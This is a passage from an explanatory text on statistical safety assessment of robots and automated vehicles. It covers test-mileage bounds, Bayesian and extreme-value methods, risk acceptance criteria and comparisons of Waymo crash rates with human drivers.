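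Nobody can stage 2 million such encounters on a test track. The designers therefore use camera, radar and lidar channels and brake when at least two of the three detect the obstacle. In 1,000 staged encounters, the channels miss it 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid treating the first channel as perfect, Werling and colleagues add one to each number of misses and two to the number of trials. This gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two channels miss:

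p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The result is about 11 in a million, which is 22 times the permitted rate. Establishing the same figure by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the model needs a hundredth of the data. But most of this reduction depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If some cause blinded two channels once in 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would be ten times as high, and there would be a 90% chance that this never happened in the 1,000 trials.

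The full model replaces "detected" and "missed" with detection distances, which depend on factors such as speed and the obstacle's angle. A computer draws 100,000 random encounters from the model and calculates the injury risk in each. In the example, the first design causes about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, roughly seven times the rate for human drivers across all scenarios combined.

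A *sensitivity analysis* then shows which inputs affect the risk most. In a local analysis, the engineer changes one input slightly and recalculates the risk. In a global analysis, all the inputs vary over their plausible ranges. Here the car's initial speed matters most, and more precise braking would make little difference, so the designers decide to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

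### Eight states on the way to an accident

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger Markov model of an automated vehicle. Its eight states combine three conditions: whether the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In the four braking states, the vehicle either detects the hazard at once or briefly overlooks it, and both cases can end in an accident. The model counts accidents above 15 metres per second as serious and the others as minor.

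Some of the inputs are measurements. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to calculate how often vehicles move between the eight states. In 2,870 cases, for example, a vehicle driving fast between intersections began to brake but was still going fast. Of the 56 possible transitions, seven never occurred and four occurred one to four times, so those rates are very uncertain. An automated vehicle may also brake at different moments than a person would.

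The researchers could not measure how often a hazard turns into an accident, so they tried different values. The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, or just over a year of continuous driving. In each row, only the named part can fail. The driving policy decides how to respond to a hazard, and here includes any safety monitor.

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
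|---|---|---|
| Perception, overlooking 1 hazard in 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |
| Perception, overlooking 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy, at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | just over 2% |

Reducing the policy's failure rate tenfold reduced accidents about tenfold. But when both perception and the policy could fail, a hundredfold change in how often the policy failed after a late detection made almost no difference, because such an accident also requires perception to overlook the same hazard. A developer could therefore use a rough estimate for that input and focus on the policy's normal failure rate.

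The policy dominates partly because of the ranges Popov and colleagues chose. They describe both perception figures as probably very optimistic. If accidents keep rising in proportion to the share of hazards overlooked, a system that overlooks one hazard in 70 would cause as many accidents as the failing policy, and perception would deserve at least as much attention.

The model also helps decide which part of perception to improve first. A given miss probability causes the most serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, so Popov and colleagues would start there and then turn to high-speed intersections. At low speed, they would start with intersections and then turn to the stretches between them.

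They are more cautious about the absolute figures. The model has only one type of hazard, which always calls for braking, and it leaves out accidents that even a perfect automated vehicle could not avoid. Comparing its output directly with national accident statistics would make the vehicle look too safe.

### Which errors cancel out

An engineer can still use a model with doubtful numbers to compare designs if the errors affect each design equally. In the hospital example, the engineer guessed that half of the patients can't step aside. If the true share is a quarter, the risk is half as high for every robot the hospital might buy, so the same robot is still the safest.

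An error about shared causes doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose the hospital can either add a third sensor or replace the camera with a different kind of sensor that has the same miss rate but shares only 1% of its misses with the scanner. The table gives failures to stop per million encounters, including 4 from the brakes. It assumes that a shared cause would blind the third sensor too.

| Design | If sensors are independent | With shared causes |
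|---|---|---|
| Scanner and camera | 5 | 55 |
| Third sensor added | 4 | 54 |
| Camera replaced | 5 | 15 |

An engineer who assumes independence would add the third sensor and see no reason to replace the camera. Under the other assumption, replacing the camera prevents 40 failures and adding a sensor prevents one. Running the model under both assumptions can still help, because it shows that the choice depends on a fraction nobody has measured.

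Popov and colleagues see their model as mainly useful in early design, when developers have to decide how often each part of a vehicle can be allowed to fail. They note that once vehicles have driven enough to establish the accident rate directly, counting the accidents would give a more certain estimate than putting the same data through the model.

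## Rare harm and the amount of testing it demands

When injuries are rare, a fleet may have to run for years before its accident record is good evidence of safety, even if nothing goes wrong.

### What an accident-free record shows

Suppose a fleet of robots causes serious injuries at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each injury is independent of the others. The number of injuries in T hours then follows the *Poisson distribution*, and the probability of having none is:

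P(no injuries in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the rate λ at which an amount of testing T would produce no harmful events only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so the limit is about 3/T.

If the target is at most one serious injury per million hours, the fleet needs 3 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take 7.5 years to log those hours.

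A robot can be safe enough and still fail this test, which requires 3 million hours without an injury. A robot with half the target injury rate has a 78% chance of failing, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 26% chance.

With one injury, the condition becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 4.74. A single injury in the 3 million hours therefore raises the upper limit from 1 to 1.58 per million hours. To keep the limit at 1, a test that allows one injury needs 4.74 million hours, or nearly 12 years for the same fleet.

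The manufacturer has to choose this longer test in advance, because extending a 3-million-hour test after an injury would give a robot right at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Their argument has four premises:

1. The public needs to know how a car compares with human drivers before it goes on general sale.
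2. Human drivers in the United States set the benchmark, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.
3. The evidence consists only of miles driven and failures observed, and every mile carries the same independent risk.
4. The test fleet has 100 cars, which drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

If C is the confidence and R is the probability of driving a mile without a death, the number of miles required without a death is ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years to drive. The table also covers two harder questions and two kinds of failure that are more common than deaths.

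| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. The 11 billion miles in the last row would take the fleet about 500 years. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

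The 100-car fleet is an obvious assumption to question. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replies that a large fleet can show in retrospect that it was safe, whereas Kalra and Paddock ask what would justify putting that fleet on the road.

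Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggests measuring crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags. Crashes are common enough for 100 cars to produce useful evidence in a year. But crash rates can be used to estimate death rates only if the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. A driverless car that avoided every parking bump but had as many motorway collisions as human drivers would have a much lower crash rate than they do and about the same death rate.

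### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made an older and more general version of the mileage argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, if a critical system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a roughly 10% chance of a catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

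Their argument runs as follows:

1. If engineers treat the other risks in numbers, they should also set a numerical limit for software and demonstrate that it meets the limit.
2. Software fails because of design faults, which particular combinations of events set off. Engineers can't reveal these faults by loading the program until it breaks, as they might with a metal bracket.
3. Running without failure provides little evidence. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 good hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.
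4. Other evidence is also too weak. Even if a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, the probability that the next will succeed is only (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the system itself.
5. Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence, but still far less than the requirement demands.

The formula in step 3 requires a billion hours of testing for a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years on one machine. Debugging doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely do. In one program, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times the new mean.

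Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers could build such a system without knowing they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. They suggest designing the surroundings so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. A robot's separate stopping function serves the same purpose.

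*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisited the argument and stood by it. It said that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment. It also denied that the argument had set a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

One injury per million hours is a thousand times less demanding than the aircraft requirement. A large robot fleet could realistically collect 3 million hours of evidence, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

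### When the assumptions fail

The rate of harm may not be constant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that stays in one city while the seasons change. Rain, darkness and glare become more or less frequent, so a summer without harm is weak evidence that the vehicle will be safe in winter.

Injuries may also come in clusters, because every robot in a fleet can run the same software. Suppose a faulty update would injure ten people before anyone could stop the fleet. An average of one injury per million hours would then mean one such event every 10 million hours. The fleet would have a 74% chance of running for 3 million hours without an injury, compared with 5% if injuries were independent, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence of safety.

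*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for dependence between test results. In its calculations for self-driving cars, the more failures occur in a row, the more testing it takes to restore confidence.

Finally, the test may not represent normal use. If a hospital tests its delivery robots in quiet corridors, but patients come within reach three times as often on the wards, the upper limit could be three times too low.

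Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's test record is too short to support its claim even when every hour is treated as perfectly relevant, it is still too short when some hours are less relevant.

### Starting with some confidence

Developers usually have some evidence about a system's safety before they test it in the field. By the time a robot reaches its first hospital, for example, engineers have tested it in simulation and may have verified its stopping function separately. *Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with the test record. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible accident rates, and updates that distribution with the data.

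When the data contain no accidents, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which engineers can seldom justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineer states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a design goal. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

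Let θ be the confidence that the accident rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the test has to rule out. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. The distance required for a final confidence of c is approximately:

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. If we are 90% confident before testing that the car's death rate is at most ε (θ = 90%), the car needs 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that its rate is at most p, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ = 10%, it needs 476 million.

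By the same formula, the robot fleet would need about 755,000 hours instead of 3 million if its engineers started out 90% confident that the robots were 100 times as safe as the target. That would take less than two years. If they started out 10% confident, it would take 13 years. The method saves time only if their initial confidence is above about 50%.

The 95% also means something different in each calculation. In the Poisson calculation, a robot whose rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian one, there is at least a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, provided the engineers' starting beliefs are right.

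Zhao and colleagues suggest basing those prior beliefs on the record of similar systems and on verification of simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, object that there is no standard way to turn such experience into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend treating all rates as equally likely beforehand, which removes the reduction in testing.

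The method also requires a lot of driving after a fatal accident. Zhao and colleagues calculate the distance needed to show a rate below about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles when one death has occurred. The distance is 1.15 billion miles if all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, but 3.88 billion if there was 90% confidence that the car met its design goal. It rises because, after a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%.

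### Whether an update resets the count

The Poisson bound applies to one version of a system. If the manufacturer updates the robots every month and restarts the count each time, the fleet of 100 collects only about 33,000 hours per version. The upper limit is then 90 injuries per million hours, which is 90 times the target, however many years the fleet runs.

Starting the tests again can be justified even when an update only changes the colour of a warning light, though it seems excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount. Engineers could be confident that a fix introduced no new fault only after the program had run for a long time without one appearing.

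Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise based on how confident an assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many further miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles |
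|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% therefore adds 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the design goal, while the case for the new one rests only on a comparison with the old. An assessor who could directly justify 90% confidence in the new version would do better to assess it from scratch. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city.

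Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this avoids a separate road test for each software change if the replay is validated and the hardware stays the same. A new sensor, or even a new mounting position, still requires new road data. Replay can show whether a car would have braked for a harmless shadow, but not what a robot would have met if the new software had turned it left instead of right.

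A developer can also limit the harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which combines staged deployment with conservative Bayesian inference. The early stages limit the risk, and safe operation gradually justifies stronger predictions.

### Learning from near misses

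A robot may come close to people every day without touching anyone. *Extreme-value theory* uses the closest of these encounters to estimate the probability of contact. Under certain conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows the generalised extreme-value distribution:

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

To apply this to a robot, an engineer records the robot's smallest distance from a person each week and negates it, so that the closest approach becomes the largest value. Here μ is a typical weekly value, σ is the spread, and ξ determines how quickly the tail falls off. Contact means a distance of zero, so the probability of contact in any week is 1 − G(0).

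Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's closest approach to a person each week is typically 50 cm, with a spread of 5 cm. If the shape parameter ξ is 0, the robot touches someone about once in 420 years. If ξ is 0.1, it touches someone about once in 20 years, and if ξ is −0.1, contact is impossible. A hundred weeks of records would not reliably distinguish these three values of ξ.

Betschinske and colleagues nevertheless find the approach very promising. They cite studies of ordinary driving in which it gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a test that counts collisions. But the estimates depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose.

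The collisions must also be extreme versions of the near misses. A robot that sees people and passes them at 50 cm may hit someone because its camera fails to detect them. Its record of careful passes contains little information about how often the camera fails in this way.

### Making dangerous situations common

In a simulator, engineers can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real life and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated harm rate is:

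estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot harms someone in trial i and 0 otherwise. The weight p/q reduces the influence of scenarios that the test makes too common.

Suppose a child runs in front of a robot once in 10,000 encounters, and the robot hits the child in 1% of those cases. The true rate is one collision per million encounters. If the engineers put a running child in half of 10,000 simulated trials, they should see about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million trials to produce 50 collisions.

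The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose reflections in glass doors confuse the robot, and the engineers don't know this. The problem arises once in 100,000 real encounters and causes a collision half the time, which adds five collisions per million encounters to the one from other causes. If only one in a million test scenarios includes the problem, there is a 99% chance that it never appears in the 10,000 trials. The engineers then report one collision per million, with a standard error of about 14%, and can't tell from the data that the true rate is six per million.

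If the situation does appear and causes a collision, that trial has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate about a thousandfold. The estimator is right on average only because of such rare jumps. If the simulator can't produce reflections, even a billion trials won't correct the error. The weights also depend on real frequencies, so if children run out ten times as often as the engineers assume, the estimated collision rate is ten times too low.

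Researchers often use importance sampling in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no work that applied it to road testing, where a route has so many relevant features that the weights are hard to calculate.

### A target for automatic braking

Betschinske and colleagues examined these methods because road testing is expensive even for modest driver-assistance systems. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an obstacle that isn't there and cause the car behind to crash into it. They work through an example in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when a vehicle's parts work as designed:

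1. The hazardous behaviour is unintended braking.
2. The benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The system must not brake unintentionally more often than that.
3. Traffic statistics give the acceptable rate, A, as the annual number of such collisions divided by the total distance driven.
4. The *validation target*, the distance the car must cover without unintended braking, is τ = −ln(α)/A, where 1 − α is the required confidence.

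If human drivers caused one rear-end collision every 500,000 km, the Poisson bound would require a self-driving car to drive 1.5 million km without causing one to show, at 95% confidence, that its collision rate is no higher. At 99% confidence, the distance would be 2.3 million km. At 63%, the multiplier −ln(α) is 1, so the car would only have to drive 500,000 km, the average distance between human collisions.

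A single unintended braking event fails the test. Depending on how severe it could have been, the developers may then have to modify the system and start again.

The benchmark counts every unintended braking as a collision, which is cautious because the road behind is often empty. If only one unintended braking in 20 caused a collision, the permitted rate would be 20 times as high and the test distance would fall to 75,000 km. Justifying the shorter distance requires knowing this fraction, which may vary with the system and where people drive it.

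Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving. Some are well developed but reduce it only slightly. Wald's sequential test, for instance, lets a test continue after an unintended braking. But at 99% confidence, it can shorten the minimum distance only if the developers accept a chance of about 92% or more that a good enough system will fail.

Testing selected scenarios in simulation or on a track could save far more driving, but there is no accepted way to convert the results into equivalent kilometres or to decide when the scenarios cover enough of real traffic. The researchers, who describe their ratings as subjective, conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing. Scenario testing would probably still require some road driving, because engineers use driving data to check which scenarios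 they have missed.

### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, are more optimistic that calculation can replace test mileage. They propose proving that a system's residual risk, the probability of failure across all the scenarios it will meet, is below a stated threshold. They accept that nobody can prove a household robot or self-driving car safe in every possible scenario, and they reject ordinary simulated testing because it can make a system look safer than it is.

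The engineers first identify a set of scenarios in which they can prove mathematically that the system never fails. For the rest, they sample scenarios in simulation and show that:

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < threshold

The sampling error arises because the number of trials is finite. The system error is the change in the failure rate caused by differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and the environment error is the change caused by differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Adding all three is cautious because some of the errors may cancel out in practice.

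This makes explicit what a simulated test usually leaves out, but the system and environment errors are very hard to bound. Suppose the threshold is one failure per million scenarios, and a robot completes 10 million simulated scenarios without failing. The sampling error is at most 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence, which leaves 7 in 10 million for the other two errors together. If the engineers could bound those errors only by running matched real trials and finding no discrepancies, they would need about 4.3 million real trials. Without a simulator, they could establish the original threshold with 3 million.

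The proposal therefore depends on finding ways to measure the gap between simulation and reality with fewer resources. He and colleagues suggest measuring the differences in perception, decision-making and control separately, and using real data to correct the simulator where it is least accurate. They acknowledge that these errors are difficult to calculate and present a roadmap rather than a finished method. They also propose lowering the threshold in stages as the system improves.

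Statistical proof is much easier when the permitted failure rate is higher. For robots that handle goods, He and colleagues mention a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items. About 30,000 real picks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a robot meets this threshold, and a robot that picked an item every ten seconds would finish them in three and a half days.

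## Acceptable risk and the comparison with people

A robot that picks 30,000 items in a row without failing has probably met a limit of one failure in 10,000, but passing the test doesn't establish that the limit was right. Engineers can estimate a risk from evidence, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it, and two people who agree on the estimate can decide differently.

An *acceptance criterion* is the level of residual risk (the risk left after safety measures are in place) below which people may use a system. ISO 21448, the car standard behind the automatic-braking example, lists several rationales for setting one and permits others, according to Betschinske and colleagues. Developers therefore have some freedom to choose a rationale, and their choice can determine whether a system is judged acceptable.

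### Four verdicts on one robot

Suppose a care home is considering a robot that lifts residents from bed to chair. In this example, which uses invented figures, the robot would drop and kill 6 residents per million a year. Carers cause 12 such deaths per million when they lift by hand and 4 when they use a ceiling hoist. A second grip sensor would lower the robot's death rate from 6 to 5 per million and cost £4 per resident a year.

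*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) requires every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The sensor costs £4 million for each death it prevents. If the home values preventing a death at £10 million, as the hospital did in an earlier example, the robot is unacceptable until it has the sensor.

*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the natural death rate of the people least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. A new technology may raise that rate by only a small fraction. If the rate is 200 per million a year and the permitted fraction is a twentieth, the limit is 10 per million a year. The robot is acceptable under that limit. The limit is the same for residents in their eighties, although their death rate is far higher.

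The third rationale, often known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, is that a new system must be *at least as good as existing systems*. The existing hoist has 4 deaths per million, so the robot fails this test with or without the sensor.

A *positive risk balance* requires the robot to cause fewer harms than the human activity it replaces. The robot causes half as many deaths as lifting by hand, so it passes that comparison. But if the home's carers already use hoists, the balance is negative, because lifting with hoists causes fewer harms than the robot does.

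The rationales also need different data. Betschinske and colleagues list population statistics for MEM, the criteria of comparable systems for GAMAB, a study of feasible safety measures for ALARP, and an estimate of the harm prevented for a positive risk balance.

The verdict can change again once the robot is in use. If lifting becomes so easy that residents get up three times as often, deaths from robot lifts would rise to 18 per million a year. That is above the MEM limit and more than lifting by hand causes, although each robot lift is still half as dangerous as a manual one. Some residents might think the extra hours out of bed were worth the risk.

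### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the best-documented comparison between a machine and the people it replaces. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and are slightly too narrow because they treat the human rate as exactly known.

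| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections; human drivers would have had 404. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

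*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains the front-to-rear figure. The study, carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. It counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The analysis is independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and on the crash reports that Waymo must file with US regulators.

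*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every US operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The mix agrees with the pattern in Waymo's crash rates, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

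Insurance claims are another check, because the other party has a financial reason to report the damage. In a peer-reviewed study led by the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo collaborated on both studies.

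The estimates have also remained stable as mileage has grown. Jang writes that Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, and the figure is 82% at 38 times that distance.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring an average of 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

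At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If a fleet had two over that distance, its true average could be between 0.2 and 7.2. That range includes six, so even a record three times as good as the human one wouldn't show that the fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes. The serious-injury figures don't show this either, since a car could prevent most serious injuries without preventing the same share of deaths.

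Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the crash and the car.

### Building the human reference

Every percentage so far depends on a human crash rate that researchers had to construct. Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers also cover different events. Until a change in 2025, US rules required operators of driverless cars to report any contact, including a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports, which described 977 separate incidents. After they removed incidents that happened on private property,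 happened with the automation off or weren't really crashes, 736 remained. They judged that 159 of these were, or might have been, worth reporting to the police.

Towing isn't a reliable sign of how severe a crash was. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

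Waymo instead raises the human crash rate, because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could distort the comparison more. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. The US figures for human drivers are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the second figure would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is in comparison.

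The choice of roads matters most in San Francisco. The table compares human injury-crash rates per million miles from the two sources. The middle column shows Teoh and colleagues' figures after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Teoh and colleagues | With the correction | Waymo's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
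| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction is enough to explain the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's reference is still 3.6 times the corrected figure from Teoh and colleagues. The most likely reason is that they used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crash rates are higher in dense districts. Waymo's method is the better match for a downtown taxi, but it makes the result depend on the weighting. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its reference and 64% below the corrected figure.

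Police records can distort the comparison in the other direction. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% below in Phoenix. But injuries occurred in 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. If so, the human rate there is too low, and Waymo's advantage is larger than 35%.

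Both sources exclude freeways, but neither can compare Waymo with human drivers at the same time of day or speed limit, because nobody publishes human mileage in that detail. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though the limit is unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars do most of their driving on slow streets, some of the reduction in injuries is due to those streets.

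### Which driver, and whose fault?

The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026) calls the average driver a safety bar that is "way too low". Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate reference because it reflects how people really drive, but they add that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe".

A stricter reference would include only sober, attentive drivers, but nobody has data on how many miles they drive. Suppose, hypothetically, that impaired and distracted driving made up 10% of human miles and caused half of the injury crashes. The remaining driving would then have 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's reference of 3.77. Waymo's rate would be 68% below this stricter reference, rather than 82% below the current one.

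Researchers have tried two other comparison groups. The follow-up insurance study still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims when the comparison was with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, a natural comparison for a taxi. At the time, though, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles to the state regulator, too few to conclude much about injuries.

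Waymo's comparison includes every crash regardless of fault, because fault is a legal question. This is cautious in one respect, since a crash counts against Waymo even when someone else hits its stationary robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the likely main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and a possible one in 5 more. But comparing those 10 with all crashes involving human drivers would be wrong, because many of those are also the other driver's fault.

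Jang measures something close to fault by dividing the number of rear-end crashes in which a vehicle strikes another by the number in which it is struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it is 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they strike another vehicle about once for every eight times they are struck. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing other vehicles to hit the cars from behind. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact, and Teoh and colleagues' estimate that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often also counts against it.

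The operators write the crash descriptions, so judgements of fault based on them call for caution. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore based the ratio on the recorded contact points, whereas Teoh and colleagues judged fault from the descriptions.

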